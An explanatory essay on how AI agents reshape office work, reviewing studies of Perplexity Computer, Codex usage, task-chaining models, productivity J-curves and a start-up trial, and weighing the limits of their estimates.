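Most people who use chat at work are not programmers. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared two products from Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine. Search answers questions like a chat assistant, and Computer is an agent that carries out whole jobs. The researchers found 10,000 cases in which the same person had sent both products nearly the same opening request.

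Computer worked by itself for an average of 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for Search. The researchers estimate that the jobs took a person 269 minutes with Search and 36 minutes with Computer, saving 87% in time and 94% in cost. After the first request, Computer users were more likely than Search users to ask for checks or additions to the work. They also showed dissatisfaction 55% less often after their requests.

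The human times are estimates, however. According to Yang's article version of *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, the researchers estimated how long an experienced person would need to do each of Computer's actions, such as creating a file, by hand. They also assumed that supervising Computer took ten minutes, which is added to the agent's 26 minutes to give the total of 36. The saving would disappear only if they had overestimated the manual times about sevenfold, or if supervision really took about four hours.

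Other assumptions could matter more. The estimate assumes that the person would have needed to take every action the agent took, but an agent may take unnecessary steps, and someone doing the job by hand may settle for a simpler result. People who send the same request to both products may do so because Search has just failed to give them what they needed, in which case these jobs suit agents unusually well. The users were early adopters already comfortable with AI. In interviews with 25 of them, estimates ranged from 5 to 300 times as fast as their old ways of working, which is too wide a range to tell much about a typical job.

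People who started using Computer then sent more requests to Search each day than similar people who did not, perhaps because the agent freed up time for more small questions. Early chat users may therefore keep using their old skills alongside the new ones. About 23% of the requests to Computer included a kind of work that had not appeared in the Search requests. The time saved on that work is hard to define, since people may not otherwise have attempted much of it.

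The study also supports the weak reading, this time for many kinds of office work. It offers no evidence on the strong reading because it assigns everyone the same ten minutes of supervision. If one person needs ten minutes to brief an agent and check its work and another needs an hour, their total times are 36 and 86 minutes, including the agent's 26. Both are far below the estimated 269 minutes, but the first person could supervise six times as many jobs in a day.

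## Reorganising work around agents

One person can supervise many more agent jobs than another partly because of skill and partly because of how the work is organised: which steps the agent does in one go, where a person checks the results, and whether a good brief already exists. When factories switched from steam to electricity, their layout similarly held back the gains for decades.

### Electric motors in steam-age factories

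In a steam-powered factory, one large engine drove all the machines. When electricity arrived, according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), many owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and left the machines where they were. The larger gains came when firms used smaller motors to power machines separately, because they could then arrange the floor to suit the work. This took decades to spread, partly because redesigning a plant was expensive. Johnston and colleagues retell this history in their study of Codex.

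A bookkeeper who asks an agent for one formula at a time is using a new tool in an old workflow, like a factory that replaced its engine but kept its old floor plan. Johnston and colleagues think offices may adapt faster than factories did, because people can try out a new workflow easily. The bookkeeper can rewrite their own briefs in an afternoon, but rules about who must approve a payment or who may see the bank records are harder to change, and those rules can stop an agent halfway through a job.

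Measured productivity can fall while a firm reorganises. The economists Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson named this pattern the productivity J-curve, after a line that dips before it climbs. Firms that adopt a technology like the computer also have to retrain staff and redesign procedures. Statistics include the hours spent on this work but not the new procedures it produces, so measured productivity falls. Later the procedures raise output, and measured productivity rises faster than actual productivity because the statistics did not count the procedures as an investment.

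The bookkeeper's productivity could follow a J-curve over a few weeks. In the first week, each reconciliation takes 40 minutes with a chat assistant, so the bookkeeper completes 60 in 40 hours. In the second week, the bookkeeper spends 20 hours writing a brief for an agent, testing it on old invoices and building a check, and completes only 30. From the third week, each reconciliation takes 15 minutes, so the bookkeeper could complete 160 a week if there were that many to do. A manager who looked only at the second week would think the agent had halved productivity.

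In Parente's model, output dips because firms lose expertise when they switch. The bookkeeper's dip has a different cause, since the bookkeeper would spend the 20 hours even with perfect skill. The two dips look the same in output records, but the bookkeeper's colleagues can also use the brief and skip most of the second week.

### One check or five

*Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) offers a theory of why the arrangement of steps in a job matters so much with AI. It treats a job as a fixed sequence of steps. A person can do a step by hand, give it to the AI and check the result, or give the AI several steps in a row, called a chain, and check only the last. In the paper's example, a data scientist defines a business question, finds data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. They might do the first and last steps by hand and let the AI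 run the middle three as a chain, reading only the draft report.

The AI gets a step right with probability q, and each round of prompting and checking takes the person t minutes. If the result is wrong, the person tries again until it is right, so a step takes t/q minutes on average. If the AI did all five steps, they would take the person:

- t₁/q₁ + t₂/q₂ + t₃/q₃ + t₄/q₄ + t₅/q₅ minutes with a check after every step
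- t₅/(q₁ × q₂ × q₃ × q₄ × q₅) minutes with one check at the end

Checking once, after all five steps, saves four rounds of prompting and checking, but more attempts fail because every step has to go right in the same attempt. The table assumes that every round takes 10 minutes and that the AI is equally reliable at every step.

| Chance that the AI gets a step right | Minutes with a check after every step | Minutes with one check at the end |
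|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 320 |
| 70% | 71 | 59 |
| 80% | 63 | 31 |
| 90% | 56 | 17 |
| 95% | 53 | 13 |

Checking once is faster than checking every step when the AI gets each step right more than about two thirds of the time. Even with a perfect AI, the work takes at least 50 minutes if someone checks every step, compared with a minimum of 10 minutes with one check. Chat assistants impose step-by-step checking because the person has to carry each answer to the next step. An experienced chat user who keeps checking every step with an agent will gain little from each new model.

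The model assumes that checking the finished job takes no longer than checking its last step. If the final check took 25 minutes instead of 10, the AI would have to get each step right more than 84% of the time before one final check was better than checking every step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues argue that the same reasoning holds for a longer check, as long as each extra step adds less time to the check than doing that step separately would take. They also assume that the person always notices a failure, so the formula leaves out the harm from missed mistakes, such as an instalment marked as a duplicate.

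Giving the AI a step it usually gets wrong can even save time. In one of the researchers' examples, the first of three steps takes a person 25 minutes, and the AI gets it right 95% of the time. The second takes 6 minutes by hand, and the AI gets it right only 30% of the time. The third takes 8 minutes by hand or 4 to check, and the AI gets it right 90% of the time. If each step were assigned separately to take as little of the person's time as possible, the person would do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Giving the AI all three, checking only the final result and retrying after each failure takes an average of 15.6 minutes, although about three attempts in four fail. Doing the second step by hand would avoid the AI's failures there, but the person would then have to do the first step as well. The time saving depends on failed attempts having no consequence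 beyond the 4-minute check, so it would not apply to an agent that sends payments.

The order of the steps also affects how long a job takes. In another example, a job has two steps that suit AI and two that don't. If they alternate, the fastest option is to do everything by hand, which takes 28 minutes. If the two suitable steps are next to each other, the AI can do them as a chain, and the job takes about 24 minutes. The bookkeeper may be able to create such a chain by getting the manager to approve the allowance for bank fees before the agent starts instead of halfway through.

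### Workflows that go out of date

The same theory implies that better AI can bring small gains for a while and then large ones, but only for people who reorganise their work. Demirer, Horton and colleagues describe a job with two steps, one easy for AI and one hard. As the AI's reliability on the easy step rises from 50% to 92%, the person should keep doing the hard step by hand, and the job's time falls only from 14 minutes to about 10. Above about 92%, it becomes best to have the AI do both steps in a chain, without a check on each one. At 99%, the chain takes 4.5 minutes, compared with about 8 if the person still checks each step.

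An office that designed a good workflow in the spring could therefore have a poor one by the autumn without changing anything. This weakens the idea that an early lead in workflow must grow over time. Early adopters have to notice each time the best arrangement changes, while a firm that starts late can design for the AI available at the time. Early adopters still have an advantage if they have learned to test how much work they can hand over to AI.

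The researchers tested parts of the theory using lists of the tasks in each US occupation, ratings of what AI can do, and Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. The tasks people gave to AI were next to each other more often than chance would predict. Similar tasks were more likely to go to AI in jobs where the neighbouring tasks did too. People gave AI a smaller share of the tasks that suit it when those tasks were scattered through a job. The lists don't record the order of tasks, so the researchers had a language model put them in order. They found the same patterns in business processes that practitioners had written down in sequence. These tests concern who does each step and don't measure time saved.

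An employee can chain only the steps in their own job, so the way the employer divides work limits how far an individual's workflow can mature. If a colleague in another department has to export the bank records, the chain can't include that step until the firm changes who does what. In the longer-run version of the model, firms redraw jobs, and each handover between workers takes time. Better AI could make jobs broader or narrower, depending on whether it does more to reduce the skill that a broad job requires or the time that handovers take.

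### How Codex users organise their work

Johnston and colleagues used four measures to look for signs that people were reorganising their work: how many agents people ran at once, how long the agents ran, how large the tasks were, and whether people reused instructions. OpenAI employs four of the six researchers and paid the other two as contractors.

Skills are sets of reusable instructions that can also include programs and reference documents. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. These figures include skills that come with the product, such as image generation, so someone who only asked for a picture would count. But most of the growth came from skills that users or firms wrote and from plugins, which bundle skills with connections to other software.

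Some of these users had started recently. The number of weekly Codex users grew more than fivefold between 1 January and 1 June, so fewer than a fifth of June's users can have been active at New Year. Even if all of those used skills in June, about a quarter of skill users had not been active at New Year, though some may have been existing users on holiday. People evidently don't need to use Codex for long before they start reusing instructions, but the count doesn't show whether the instructions were any good.

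People also gave agents larger tasks. In December 2025, 35.4% of a sample of individual account holders sent at least one request that would have taken an experienced person an hour or more, and by May the share was 70.2%. For requests estimated at eight hours or more, the share rose from 2.1% to 25.6%. An AI model estimated these times from the requests, and the sample included only people who let OpenAI train on their data. The increases reflect both better models and more practice.

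OpenAI's own staff organise their work around agents far more than its customers do:

| | Individual accounts | Business accounts | OpenAI staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ran two agents at once in the week to 11 June | 63.9% | 67.4% | 10.7% |
| Used a skill in the week to 11 June | 25.7% | 30.4% | 96.2% |
| Recent growth in daily agent running time among the top 1% of users | about 50% | about 25% | about 88% |

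Nearly 29% of OpenAI staff ran five or more agents at once at some point in that week. The median employee's agents ran for a total of 2.5 hours on 11 June, while those of the top 1% ran for about 71 hours a day, the equivalent of about three agents running around the clock.

All three groups can use similar models, so Johnston and colleagues argue that the differences must come from things like access to files, training and what managers expect. This fits the proposition that results depend on the user, or at least on where the user works. But OpenAI's staff have unlimited use, sit near the people who build the tool and work for a company that wants them to use it, and many of them would be good with any software. The table shows what is possible with very few obstacles, and most firms couldn't reproduce it by copying OpenAI's habits.

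The study found that the OpenAI departments that were late to start using Codex adopted it faster than the engineers had. In January 2026, engineers were already doing more than half of their AI work in Codex, measured by text produced, while the legal and recruiting teams were doing almost none. Their share reached about 20% by early April, then rose to 75% within a month during a company-wide push that included training sessions. These teams could learn from colleagues who had already made the mistakes.

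However, this is a change in which tool they used, not in how well they used it. The median legal employee generated 13 times as many tokens a month in June as in November, but that does not mean the legal team handled 13 times as many contracts.

### Heavy-use firms and what workers report

OpenAI's data on its business customers show a similar gap between firms. In the top tenth of firms, ranked by tokens per active user, 21% of active users use plugins each week and 19% use skills, compared with 9% and 3% at typical firms. Part of this gap comes from the ranking method, because agents that work through plugins and skills use a lot of tokens.

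OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reports that US public companies that bought its business product held more assets, employed more people and invested more in research than those that didn't. If the buyers later outperform their rivals, AI will be only one possible reason.

According to the same summary, early-career employees sent 13 more messages a week than executives six months after adoption, and OpenAI suggests they may have a comparative advantage in using AI. This is weak evidence that newcomers have an advantage, because the number of messages is a poor guide to skill. Executives spend more of the week in meetings. Someone who hands an agent a day's work in one message will also send fewer messages than someone who asks a chat assistant for one formula at a time, so the extra messages could reflect a less mature workflow. The comparison is by career stage and doesn't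 show who started using AI first.

Microsoft surveyed 20,000 people in ten countries who use AI at work. *Agents, human agency, and the opportunity for every organization* (2026), the company's report, attributes 67% of the impact that people reported from AI to their employer's culture, managers and training practices, and 32% to their own attitudes and habits. Microsoft's analysts calculated these shares by building a model that predicts the reported impact from 29 factors and measuring how much each factor contributed to the predictions.

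All of the answers came from the same people at the same time, and Microsoft says in its notes that the links are not causal. People who like their employer may give high marks to everything, including AI. "Impact" includes whether AI makes people more likely to stay at their company, and people would naturally be more inclined to stay at a good workplace anyway. One of the questions about company culture is whether people there are confident in their ability to use AI, so some individual skill counts as a feature of the organisation.

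Microsoft also sums up its results as "Workers are ready. Their organizations aren't." It found that 10% of people had high personal readiness and an unready employer, while 5% had the reverse. But it scored both kinds of readiness relative to the middle of the sample, so these shares can't show whether workers overall are readier than their organisations.

People's answers about incentives are more useful. Forty-five per cent said it felt safer to concentrate on current goals than to redesign their work with AI, and only 13% said their employer would reward them for redesigning it even if they missed their targets. This is a practical version of the impatience in Jovanovic and Nyarko's model. A bookkeeper who would fall 30 reconciliations behind in the week of reorganising, and have to explain why, has good reason to carry on as before.

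Broader surveys of firms do not settle whether reorganising work causes better results. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that US firms that use AI in more parts of their business tend to perform better. Good management could explain both the wider use and the better performance. *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that structured management predicted which factories used AI, but their earlier productivity did not. In *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026), more than 80% of firms reported that AI had had no effect on their productivity or employment over the previous three years. Most firms may not have reorganised yet, or reorganising may matter less than its advocates believe.

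### A trial that showed firms how others had reorganised

An experiment can get around this problem. *Mapping AI into Production* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2026) reports one with 515 fast-growing start-ups. All of them received AI credits, access to the leading models and technical training, according to *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?* from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard. A randomly chosen group also studied cases of firms that had reorganised their production, teams and business models around AI, while the others attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. Because both groups had the same tools and technical training, the trial isolated the effect of ideas about where to use AI.

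The start-ups that studied the cases found 44% more uses for AI, mostly in product development and strategy. They completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to gain paying customers, and had 1.9 times the revenue of the others. They wanted 39.5% less outside investment, and their demand for staff did not change. One start-up built a chain like those Demirer, Horton and colleagues describe, in which AI classified jobs, checked them against regulations and priced the bids. That start-up went from no revenue to $40,000 during the programme without hiring technical staff.

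The trial is the best evidence that learning how to reorganise causes gains, but several things limit it:

- The revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms. A few very successful start-ups can raise an average a great deal, so a typical one may have gained much less than 1.9 times.
- The registration of the trial, *AI and Early Stage Venture Formation* (Kim, Kim and Koning, 2025), lists revenue as a secondary outcome. The main ones were the number of AI uses, an index of progress, and whether the firm survived for six months. Firms report their own AI uses, and founders who had just studied dozens of examples might simply remember more of them.
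- The registration counted 585 start-ups, 70 more than the published analysis. The researchers expected to lose about that many, but the comparison would be biased if different kinds of firms dropped out of the two groups.
- The cases covered business models as well as workflows, so some firms may have gained from a better idea for a product and not from organising their work differently.

Even with these limits, the trial is evidence against the view that workflow maturity merely accompanies success. It doesn't show that the gap between heavy-use and typical firms in OpenAI's data has the same cause, because those firms weren't randomly assigned. The most reasonable conclusion is that reorganising raises output for some firms, but we can't determine by how much from the usage data, which probably exaggerate the effect.

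The trial also suggests how newcomers could catch up with firms that started earlier. In a few weeks, the founders learned from written cases and workshops what other firms had found out by trial and error.

### What older factories lost

Start-ups have hardly any old workflow to take apart. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines tens of thousands of American manufacturing businesses that had established workflows. The data come mostly from Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021, before chat assistants, when industrial AI meant systems such as cameras that spot defects and software that forecasts sales.

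Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. A plant one standard deviation above average in AI use had productivity 1.33% lower than similar plants. With a statistical method meant to isolate the effect of AI, the estimated loss grew to about 44%. The researchers think this larger estimate applies only to businesses whose decision to adopt AI depended on whether they had the expertise. The losses seem to reflect real disruption, because stocks of half-finished goods rose and plants bought more robots. In the original J-curve, by contrast, much of the dip comes from investment that statistics miss.

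Older plants accounted for much of the loss. About half of their decline was associated with abandoning management practices that had worked before, such as routine reviews of performance figures. McElheran told MIT Sloan that "AI isn't plug-and-play" and that the change brings friction, especially for established firms. The equivalent in the bookkeeper's office would be dropping a second person's monthly review because the agent now matches the invoices. A mature workflow with agents probably keeps many of the old checks and moves them to where mistakes now occur.

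The early adopters later grew faster than other firms, as the J-curve predicts, but that comparison includes only those that survived the dip. Among younger plants, greater AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in output per worker between 2017 and 2021. *Beyond Copy-and-Paste* (Ahmed, 2026) reports a similar advantage for new game studios. Based on 20 interviews, it concludes that studios designed around AI from the start were moving ten times as fast as those still experimenting at the margins. Interviews can't establish a figure like that, and they tend to miss new studios that have already failed.

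The closest parallel among firms to the claim about people comes from factories, where experience with the old way of working made the change more costly. But an office can undo a failed change far more easily than a factory can.

### Whether newcomers can inherit a workflow

The chaining formula gives an idea of how much time a new employee could gain from a saved brief. In the five-step example above, suppose that the bookkeeper's brief raises the chance that the agent gets each step right from 80% to 90%. With one check at the end, the time per job falls from 31 minutes to 17. A newcomer who receives the brief on the first day would then be faster than a veteran who types a new request every month, but only until the veteran got a copy. Because anyone in the office can use the brief, this advantage doesn't show whether starting late is better.

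Most newcomers have little written guidance to inherit so far. Only 3% of active users at the typical firms in OpenAI's data use skills in a given week. In a Microsoft survey, only 26% of the most advanced users and 19% of the rest said their teams' rules for agents, handovers and quality were documented and repeatable. People may also ignore instructions that somebody else has written, as the robotics engineers mostly did.

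No published trial appears to have given a mature set of agent instructions to a random half of a group of beginners. The nearest evidence comes from the start-ups, which learned from other firms' examples, and from the roadmap that helped the weaker students in Anand and Idan's experiment. Both suggest that written guidance can replace some experience, but neither comes from a test of people directing agents.

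Some of the knowledge a workflow depends on also stays in people's heads. Babina, He and Jiang (2026), in *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, trace firms' productivity gains from AI to durable, firm-specific knowledge that workers acquire by doing the work. A newcomer can learn from a checklist to compare the sheet with the bank balance, but probably won't get from it the designer's sense of which mistakes that check would miss.

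Inherited instructions can also preserve an old limit. A brief written when the agent got 60% of steps right might sensibly require approval after each one. Once the agent gets 95% right, that requirement takes about 40 minutes of the newcomer's time on every job, and the newcomer has no earlier experience that would lead them to question it.
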